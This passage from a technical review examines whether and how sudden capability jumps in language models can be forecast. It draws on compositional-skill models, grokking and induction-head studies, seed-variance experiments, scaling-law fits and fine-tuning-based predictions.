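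*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found a more abrupt pattern in small image generators trained to draw shapes to order. Each image had one of two shapes, one of two colours and one of two sizes, which makes eight combinations. The models trained on only four of these, a large red circle and three images that each changed one property. They learned to draw combinations with two changes next. The small blue triangle, which changes all three properties, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes through the data. The model had already learned shape and size but had been slow to learn colour. The score multiplied the probabilities of getting each property right, so poor performance on colour kept it low, while a score that added the probabilities rose smoothly.

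Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a formula. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each training step a model has the same chance q of learning any skill it still lacks. After t steps it has all of them with probability

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

If q is 1%, a model has an even chance of having one skill after 69 steps, ten skills after 269 and a hundred after 495. Learning a hundred skills therefore takes less than twice as many steps as learning ten. The rise also becomes steeper. For one skill, reaching a 90% chance takes 22 times as many steps as reaching a 10% chance, but for ten skills it takes less than three times as many. If larger models behaved this way, very complex abilities would appear in quick succession after the simple ones. The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models, and a trial on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the pattern.

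### How longer tasks shift the curve

A short calculation shows how much these predictions depend on the way individual skills improve. It is an illustration, with assumptions chosen for simplicity. Let a task need k independent steps, let p be the chance of getting each one right, and suppose that the error per step falls as a power law in training compute C:

−ln p = A / C^a

where A and a are constants. The chance of getting all k steps right is then

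success = p^k = exp(−kA / C^a)

Success is 10% when kA/C^a equals 2.30 and 90% when it equals 0.105. The ratio between these numbers is about 22, so raising success from 10% to 90% requires increasing compute by a factor of 22^(1/a), or 1.34/a orders of magnitude. This factor does not depend on the number of steps, k, but the compute needed for 50% success is proportional to k^(1/a).

The table uses a = 0.5 and sets the compute for 50% success on a one-step task to 1.

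| Steps in the task | Compute for 10% success | Compute for 50% success | Compute for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 43 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 910 | 10,000 | 430,000 |

In every row, success rises from 10% to 90% over about 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute. A task with ten times as many steps needs 100 times the compute to reach the same success rate, so models succeed at longer tasks later, but the rise is no more abrupt. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the rise takes almost four years. A forecaster with a large enough test would also get more than two years' warning before success reaches 50%, because reaching 1% takes about a forty-fourth of the compute.

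Arora and Goyal's theory gives the same rule for delay. A group of k skills requires the excess loss to fall by a factor of k. Since that loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, a is about 0.15, and doubling the number of skills takes 100 times the compute, compared with four times in the table. Okawa and colleagues' formula gives shorter delays and steeper rises because the chance of lacking a skill shrinks exponentially with training time, much faster than a power law. Theorists can therefore disagree about abruptness even if they agree that success on a task is the product of success on its parts, and measuring success on the parts would show who is right.

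Some real jumps are steeper than the table suggests. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with about 13 times the compute, and the formula reproduces this only if a is about 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.05 for the total loss. Either models improve far faster at arithmetic than at text in general, or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### When the steps are not independent

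If a model's errors cluster on a few hard questions, the curve will rise more gradually. The formula also doesn't apply to a model that corrects its own mistakes, since one wrong step no longer guarantees a wrong answer.

Skills can also fail to combine. In one experiment in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught a language model several skills separately, using prompts with irrelevant text inserted so that the model would learn to tolerate it. The model scored 100% on each skill alone. A forecaster who had tested only the separate skills and assumed the steps were independent would have predicted 100% on two skills in sequence, but the median score was 0.3%. About nine in ten outputs matched neither the right answer, nor the result of applying just one of the skills, nor the unchanged input. These skills were artificial, and a model that meets skills mixed together in ordinary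 text may combine them better.

The calculation also fails if a model acquires one skill suddenly. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps in a ten-step task right 99% of the time, but the tenth only 1% of the time. It completes the task 0.9% of the time. If its success rate on the tenth step suddenly rises to 99%, it completes the task 90% of the time. By testing the steps separately, a forecaster could learn that the model lacks one skill, but not when it will acquire it.

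Progress on a skill may be visible inside a model before its scores improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built internal features while scoring badly for a long time, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

### Are the jumps phase transitions?

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in the state of a system with many interacting parts, at a critical value of a quantity such as temperature. In a finite system, the change is spread over a range that narrows as the system grows, and a good theory predicts both the critical value and how fast the range narrows. A steep rise in test scores is not enough to show a phase transition. The rise in the calculation above is not one, because its range does not narrow however many steps the task has.

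Some authors use the term "phase transition" more freely. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and computer science, calls the phase-transition view of language models "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. But Wei and colleagues' definition predicts neither a critical value nor the width of the transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* is stricter and requires a useful toy model to give computable thresholds and widths and "not merely offer an analogy".

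*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats language models as an example of the O(N) model, a standard physical model of interacting parts, and puts a transition at about 7 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with PaLM, which beat chance on some tasks at a smaller size than GPT-3 did, and with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal losses score about the same whatever their size.

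The term "phase transition" is easier to justify for networks of skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as points in a random network and supposes that a model can combine two skills if a path connects them. Once such a network has enough links, a large share of the skills suddenly join a single cluster, which mathematicians have long known to be a true phase transition. A task that needs several skills of the same level becomes feasible around that point, while a task that mixes levels improves more smoothly because its score averages several such curves. The mathematics is sound, but nobody can use it to forecast a real model's abilities without knowing how that model's skills are linked.

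The best evidence of sharp transitions comes from tracking models during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 language models. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads and abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened at about the same point whatever the model's size. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so they all go through this change early in training, and a comparison of finished models would show no jump.

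In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) compares such changes to crystals forming in a cooled liquid, where small clusters keep dissolving until one happens to grow large enough to survive. He proposes that an ability appears when the last parts of an internal circuit line up by chance at the same moment, and that having all but one of them gives almost no benefit. If so, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts.

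He tested this by disabling parts of circuits in Pythia models. Removing one part left a median of 17% of the ability, whereas partial credit would have left 50% to 83%. He also used an earlier internal signal to forecast when an ability would appear, while the ability was still flat. The median error was 5% on six models not used to fit the forecast. In another experiment, he raised the share of relevant training text. The ability appeared in all ten runs above a certain concentration and in none of the twelve below it.

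These results concern particular circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and they predict timing within a single training run. The comparison with crystals also relies on an assumption about the randomness of training that Dong could not prove for language models. Each missing part multiplied the wait by about six in his artificial tasks but by only about 1.3 in real models, which suggests that chance plays a modest role in real models. He concludes that models assemble most of a circuit in stages that are useful by themselves, and that only a small final step is left to chance. A forecaster could monitor the earlier stages.

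### Which jumps would remain in larger models

If Michaud and colleagues or Dong are right, larger models will keep acquiring single skills all at once, and scoring those skills more finely won't smooth the curve. If Arora and Goyal are right, or if Okawa and colleagues' explanation carries over to language models, forecasters can see gradual progress by measuring the component skills. Performance on the whole task may still go from useless to reliable over a short range, as Barak pointed out, but forecasters would have warning from the component scores.

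Permanent jumps may still be predictable. The quantization model links when a skill appears to how often it is useful, and Dong's account links it to internal precursors. Forecasters would be unable to use these links if they could not identify the skill in advance, or if developers changed the training data between models.

To tell the theories apart, researchers would need a series of models at closely spaced scales, several seeds at each scale, and a test of one component skill with enough questions to detect very low success rates. Steady improvement in that skill would favour the theories based on combination. A flat stretch followed by a jump at about the same scale in every seed would favour discrete quanta. Jumps at widely scattered scales would favour a process that depends on chance, as in Dong's account. Researchers could also build tasks of different lengths from the same skills.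 The power-law calculation predicts that performance rises over the same number of orders of magnitude of compute for all of them, while Okawa and colleagues' formula predicts a steeper rise for longer tasks.

No published experiment combines all of this at large scale. Liu and colleagues came closest to using component skills for prediction. To estimate how a model's score on a combined task would change during training, they used its scores on other tasks that it represented internally in a similar way. The estimates matched the real curves well, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match). But their method cannot yet forecast an ability that no model has, because finding out how a model represents a task requires prompts that it has already answered correctly. They also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed, most of which had stayed near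 zero throughout training.

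## Training experiments on when an ability appears

Theorists disagree about whether a model makes progress on an ability before its score changes, and about how much depends on chance. Experimenters can investigate both questions by training many small models under controlled conditions and testing them repeatedly as they learn. They have found hidden progress in several cases, and in one case used it to forecast each run separately. They have also measured how the odds that a run acquires an ability change with model size.

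### Hidden progress before a jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, and tested it on the other half. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its score on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfect only near a million. They called this late generalisation grokking. It occurred when there was barely enough training data, while with more data the two scores tended to rise together. Grokking in this strict sense may therefore be rare in pretraining, where models see mostly new text, but it gave researchers a sudden change simple enough to analyse in detail.

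Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave networks the kind of odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used, without telling them which positions in the string mattered. Most networks stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly, but they had been gradually strengthening the relevant connections all along. If they had been searching at random, a few would have found the right positions early by luck, and none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues also proved that an idealised network's error rate stays above 49% for almost all of training, when guessing gives 50%. How long a network took depended heavily on its random starting parameters and much less on which examples it saw.

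Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. The network turns each number into rotations around a circle at five different speeds, combines the rotations and gets the answer from the result. This let them go back through training and measure how well the network did with only the parts of its output that belonged to this method, or without those parts.

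The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then built the general method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its score on new questions stayed flat. That score rose only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. But Nanda and colleagues needed to study the finished network to learn which five speeds to look for, and they could not predict when the score would jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still typically derive measures of progress from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

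### Runs that differ only in seed

In their addition experiments, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached at least 20% accuracy on the longer sums. At each model size, they measured the share of runs that succeeded and the average score of the successful runs. Both rose gradually over most of the range of model sizes. But the most common score jumped from failing to successful once enough runs succeeded. A researcher who trains one model per size is likely to get a score close to the most common one, and so to see a jump.

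For example, suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of a single jump from failure to success, which may come after any of the first four sizes. There is a 41% chance that a success is followed by a failure at a larger size. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting parameters it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

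However, none of the smallest models could do the longer sums, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point.) In a counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on, but none could handle longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a task requires a minimum model capacity, which may be well below the size at which most runs succeed. Below that minimum, counting successful runs gives a forecaster no warning that the ability will appear, because the count is always zero.

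Larger models usually had better odds of success, and more relevant training text improved the odds in much the same way. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the models with half a billion parameters split into two groups, while those with 1.5 billion consistently scored around or above the level of guessing. The larger models also split when the share of MMLU questions was lower. When the share was raised above 20%, all 80 of the smaller models scored at about the level of guessing or better.

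In one case, though, results depended more on chance in larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a wrong rule, which was to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. The wrong rule turns "the dog that doesn't bark does run" into "doesn't the dog that bark does run?" Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

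On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the models got wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded at middle widths, even though the successful runs improved steadily with width. A curve with one run per size could make it look as if models lose an ability as they grow and later regain it.

### Why small models miss a simple skill

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect of chance in ordinary language models. It used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs from different random seeds at each size. In the main test, a model was given a sequence and then the same sequence without its last item, which it had to supply. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this. At smaller sizes,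 only some runs learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

Ten successes out of ten don't rule out a true success rate of 75%, at which all ten runs would succeed about 6% of the time. The main test also used a single prompt. When the researchers compared several copying prompts in models with 410 million parameters, they kept only the runs that solved all of them, which left seven of the ten. Models learned to solve different prompts at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly than the score on any one.

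On a single prompt, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the copy saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns they had in the copy saved just after. This recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the item the model needed to copy. So attention was the part still missing just before the jump. But the two copies were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, and the experiment doesn't show how long the other parts of the ability had been in place.

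The researchers used artificial tasks to see what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one, a model had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's next state depended only on its near neighbours. The model took longer to start improving on longer rows, and with 512 cells it learned nothing in 10,000 training steps, although the rule was no more complicated. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it started to improve after about 100 steps. Models with more attention heads did better, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. That could be one reason larger models succeed more often.

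In a harder task, the model had to complete a sentence about John giving something to Mary by working out that the missing name was Mary. Baherwani and colleagues note that models trained from most random seeds often lack this ability even at about 124 million parameters, close to the size at which all ten runs passed the main copying test.

Other features of training hardly depend on randomness. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes nine Pythia runs at 160 million parameters, with different seeds, data orders or starting parameters. All nine did worse than chance for a period on a task involving repeated names, with an average accuracy of 28% at the lowest point.

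Training runs can also have similar average scores while differing in their individual answers. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 of the 50 Pythia runs of these sizes and compared their results on standard benchmarks. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy, except for two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. But pairs of runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

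### Forecasting a single run

Forecasters can predict a good deal about induction heads before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (how many passages a model processes in each training step) and the context size C (how many tokens each passage contains). They found that

tokens needed ∝ B^0.63 × C^0.38

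so doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by about 55%. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why some seeds are faster than others.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried to predict those differences. Induction needs two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head records which token came before each one, and a second head uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The previous-token head usually forms first, so Howe used it as the warning signal.

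Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and recorded when each model's previous-token score passed a threshold. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, in nearly the same order as they had passed the threshold (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order). They passed the threshold a median of 975 steps before acquiring induction, or about 15% of the run. Howe also used half the runs to calculate a range of 300 steps for each forecast of when induction would appear, and the range contained the actual time in all 15 of the other runs.

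An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs with the same correlation, 0.977, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps because it went off after the jump had started. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that a signal is useful for forecasting.

A useful alarm must also stay off when the ability never appears. Howe trained ten models on text with no repetition, where induction doesn't help prediction, and five models with a single layer, which cannot form induction in the usual way. None of the 15 set off the alarm. But this was an easy test, because the previous-token head never formed in the models trained without repetition. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps prediction even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where the models could not acquire induction, the head formed anyway and set off a false alarm every time.

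When the alarm required a small improvement in copying as well as the previous-token head, it gave no false alarms in either language. In the harder language, it ranked ten successful runs in the correct order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. But designing this alarm required knowing how the two components work together and having runs in which the ability was deliberately blocked.

The original alarm also worked in two tests for which Howe had fixed the rule beforehand. The jump fell within the forecast range in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of ten with a new language. But halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a multiple of the alarm's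 step. Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means a jump is forecast at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five new runs at another learning rate.

Changes in training can make a forecaster fail more completely. Howe also analysed 466 grokking runs. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning on familiar kinds of run, but its warning time collapsed when the training method changed. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, so they would have to retest a forecaster each time.

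Published models offer some support outside the artificial languages. In seven series of saved models from three families, the previous-token head formed before induction. One saved version of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute AllenAI, had the head after training on a billion tokens but could not yet copy. The saved versions are too far apart in training to test precise forecasts. Howe also points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Dong's forecasts have the same limitation, since he too began with circuits researchers already understood.

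### Chance in larger models

If these results hold for larger models, chance will matter less for any given ability as models grow. But models will then become able to learn harder abilities, and whether they do may again depend on the random seed. This is an extrapolation from small models. The largest model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues has less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and the largest that Zhao and colleagues used has less than a hundredth.

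Longer training might let unlucky runs catch up, since the random seed affects when an ability appears as well as whether it does. But some of the small Pythia models never learned to copy, even after training on 300 billion tokens, which is more than 20,000 per parameter for the smallest. Developers may also be able to reduce the role of chance by adding relevant text to the training data, as in the MMLU experiment, or by fine-tuning the finished model.

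Few experiments train larger models with several seeds, and most of those measure general benchmark scores rather than the appearance of a single ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, even when all eight saw the text in the same order. At that scale, a change in model design usually helped less than a lucky seed did. In a sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the same change improved the results in every matched comparison after training on better text and at least ten times as much of it. Chance can therefore hide a real improvement in small experiments. The sequel could not determine whether the amount of text or its quality made the difference.

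At 3 billion parameters, the compute budget for *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) allowed three seeds for the most important setting and one for each of the others. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thirty-fifth of what GPT-3 needed. If the compute for one frontier run costs $500 million, ten seeds would cost $5 billion.

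A frontier developer trains each model once. If the model lacks an ability, another training run of the same size might have produced it. If the model has an ability that its predecessor lacked, chance may explain why the predecessor didn't have it. With only one run of each model, nobody can tell whether chance or a true threshold in scale explains either result.

Researchers may still be able to predict how many abilities a model will gain, even if they can't predict which ones. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of acquiring each of 100 abilities. In about 95% of training runs, it would acquire between 40 and 60 of them. If many of the abilities need the same component, a model will tend to gain or miss them together, which makes the total harder to predict.

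Developers could estimate how likely a model is to acquire a particular ability by training several smaller models at each of several sizes and recording how many acquire it. Howe also recommends building a library of runs in which an ability is deliberately blocked, to measure how often an alarm goes off falsely. Both are affordable at small scale, but the developer would have to extrapolate the success rate to a much larger model, and if no small model acquires the ability, there is no rate to extrapolate.

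## Tests of forecasting large models from small ones

Forecasters can test an extrapolation from small models by training a larger model, or by leaving an existing large model out of the fit and comparing its results with the prediction. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but trends on other tasks reversed when researchers tested a model with only about five times more compute than the earlier ones. The success of forecasts has depended mostly on which tasks the forecasters chose and whether the smaller models could already do them a little.

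### Two routes from compute to a score

The direct route fits the task score to training compute. Several groups have arrived at nearly the same curve:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each task. The earlier calculation about tasks with many steps used the same curve. Suppose one model scores 20% and a model with ten times the compute scores 35%. Then −ln Q falls from 1.61 to 1.05, which means it is multiplied by 0.65. Another tenfold increase in compute should bring it to 0.68, which corresponds to a score of about 50%. On multiple-choice tests, forecasters first rescale the score so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

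In the two-stage method, forecasters first use compute to predict a model's loss on the correct answers, then use a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, with an S-shaped second curve. The loss often improves while accuracy is still flat, so the first stage can use models too weak to score well. But, as with errors in per-step accuracy, small errors in the predicted loss can become large errors in the predicted score.

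*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that task-specific losses require a closed set of answers and may not track the performance people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues found that forecasts for multiple-choice tests also have to account for the probability the model assigns to the wrong options.

### GPT-4 and the measurement of rare successes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of the direct route. OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and registered those predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

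OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. It also fitted its curve only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It was therefore predicting how fast abilities that the small models already had would improve, and the result is not evidence about problems that those models never solved.

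Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an open attempt at the same kind of forecast in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They kept sampling answers to each problem until one or two passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on the 50,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 50,000, whereas an ordinary test would record zero.

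Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the performance of the largest from the others, which had up to 1.5 billion. A single curve fitted to the whole of HumanEval predicted a pass rate of 6.55% for the largest model in one series, and the true rate was 5.99%. When they fitted each problem separately, also using the loss on the hardest ones, the prediction was 5.99%. The match was partly luck, because the same method gave larger errors elsewhere. On Emoji Movie, where a model names a film from a string of emojis, it predicted 0.31% and the true rate was 0.26%.

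The Emoji Movie task was a standard example of an emergent ability, but Hu and colleagues showed that small models were steadily improving at it. The model whose performance they predicted still failed more than 99% of the time, so they had not forecast a jump to useful performance. Their method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where rare real successes can't be distinguished from lucky guesses.

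They then tried eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit.

Multi-step reasoning does not explain the faster growth. If each step follows the formula at its own rate, the slowest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, so progress slows relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues suggest that models have several internal ways of solving such a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve based on this idea fitted the results well, but they had not used the curve to predict those results.

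### Trends that reverse or bend

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Its organisers tested models with up to 280 billion parameters and gave awards to eleven tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran these tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the models in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, while it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one.

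Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier, distracting task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models learn to ignore it. In the Hindsight Neglect task, for example, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. A model that has learned to judge by outcomes will do worse than one that guesses. Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI used this example to illustrate its statement that "Certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

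On several tasks where the trend reversed, the largest model, PaLM, still scored close to chance or no better than the smallest model. The direction of the trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example, performance no longer declined steadily on any of the four remaining tasks.

Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula for curves that bend, called a broken neural scaling law. With one bend it is:

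Q = a + b C^(−c₀) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The constant d is the compute at which the bend occurs, f controls how gradual the bend is, and c₁ is the change in slope. The slope depends on c₀ alone far below d and on c₀ + c₁ far above it. The formula can describe many past jumps, but if all the models in the fit are well below the bend, their scores contain almost no information about d or c₁.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested both formulas on held-out larger models in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Despite its extra flexibility, the broken law had an average error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler curve. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

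### Eighteen tasks in 46, or an error of two points

That two-point error seems hard to reconcile with a study published earlier the same year. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores rose abruptly, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

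The trends also depended on the text researchers used to measure loss, which has to be the same for all models when comparing models trained on different text. Models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, when loss was measured on web pages, but one collection looked much better when it was measured on program code. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

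Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, which gave more answer options per question. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 runs. The main series used the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the simple curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

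The two results measure different things. Lourie and colleagues measured how often the relation between loss and score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation. They did not test forecasts, so 39% is not a success rate for forecasting. They also counted an abrupt S-shaped rise as irregular, while the formula of Krajewski and colleagues allows for one.

The choice of tasks also matters. The 46 tasks include some from BIG-Bench, which was designed to find things that models could not do, while the twelve are popular benchmarks on which models of this size make progress. Someone picking a new task at random should expect less regularity than Krajewski and colleagues found.

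Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from their fits any runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores are noisy and the formula magnifies noise at the bottom of the scale. If a small model scores 1% after correction for guessing and one with ten times the compute scores 10%, the formula forecasts 32% for the next tenfold increase. If the small model had scored 2%, the forecast would be 26%. Excluding these runs is sensible, but it means that the forecasts begin only after a task has started to improve. They say that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

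Forecasts are also easier when the training recipe stays fixed. In another series, trained on a collection of web text called C4, eight benchmarks still followed the curve, but performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that two series trained with the same compute on different mixtures of the same sources scored differently on several benchmarks. A forecast based on compute alone will go wrong if the developer changes the mixture between the small models and the large one. Ge and colleagues got better predictions by giving more weight to the loss on tokens that were informative about a given ability.

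Some apparent irregularity comes from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how thoroughly they tuned training settings such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law with four combinations of settings at each size, found an imprecise one with 64, and got an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. A study with a few poorly tuned small models can therefore miss a real trend. These results concern loss, however, and careful tuning would not remove every reversal or threshold in task scores.

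Krajewski and colleagues also found that the direct route predicted better than the two-stage route, with average errors of about 1.5 points against 4.5 in a separate comparison. On ARC Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than the broken scaling law did but predicted the larger ones badly, so a close fit is weak evidence of a good forecast. But the two-stage route worked in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which adapted Meta's method to predict a model with eight times the compute of the largest in the fit. The model's loss on the correct answers and its overall benchmark score both matched the predicted curves. An overall score is easier to predict than the score on any single task, because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out.

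Instead of choosing a formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of public models to predict later scores from earlier ones. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because the network learns typical curve shapes from past models, its predictions could still be wrong for a new kind of jump.

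### Fine-tuning models that are still guessing

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied a case that most forecasters leave out, in which every available model scores at chance. They fine-tuned models on a task, training them further on examples of it, and found that scores began to rise in weaker models than with prompting alone. With more examples, scores began to rise in even weaker models.

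They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, and then rising in a straight line. For models fine-tuned on D examples, they fitted

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

To test this, they used saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict where models with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then left the best copies out of the fit to see how far ahead the method could predict. It gave a lead of 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, those leads equal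 five to eleven months.

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous because, by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute. That is more than the whole lead on two of the benchmarks. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but one prediction on GSM8K failed even though another based on weaker models had succeeded. New tasks would be a stricter test, because Snell and colleagues also used these four benchmarks to compare alternative formulas.

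Snell and colleagues made one forecast that nobody has been able to check, because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model large enough. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. After fine-tuning all three sizes of the model, the researchers predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

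The method predicts where improvement starts but gives little indication of how good a model will become. It also needs training examples for the task. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited number of examples may not teach all of them.

### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

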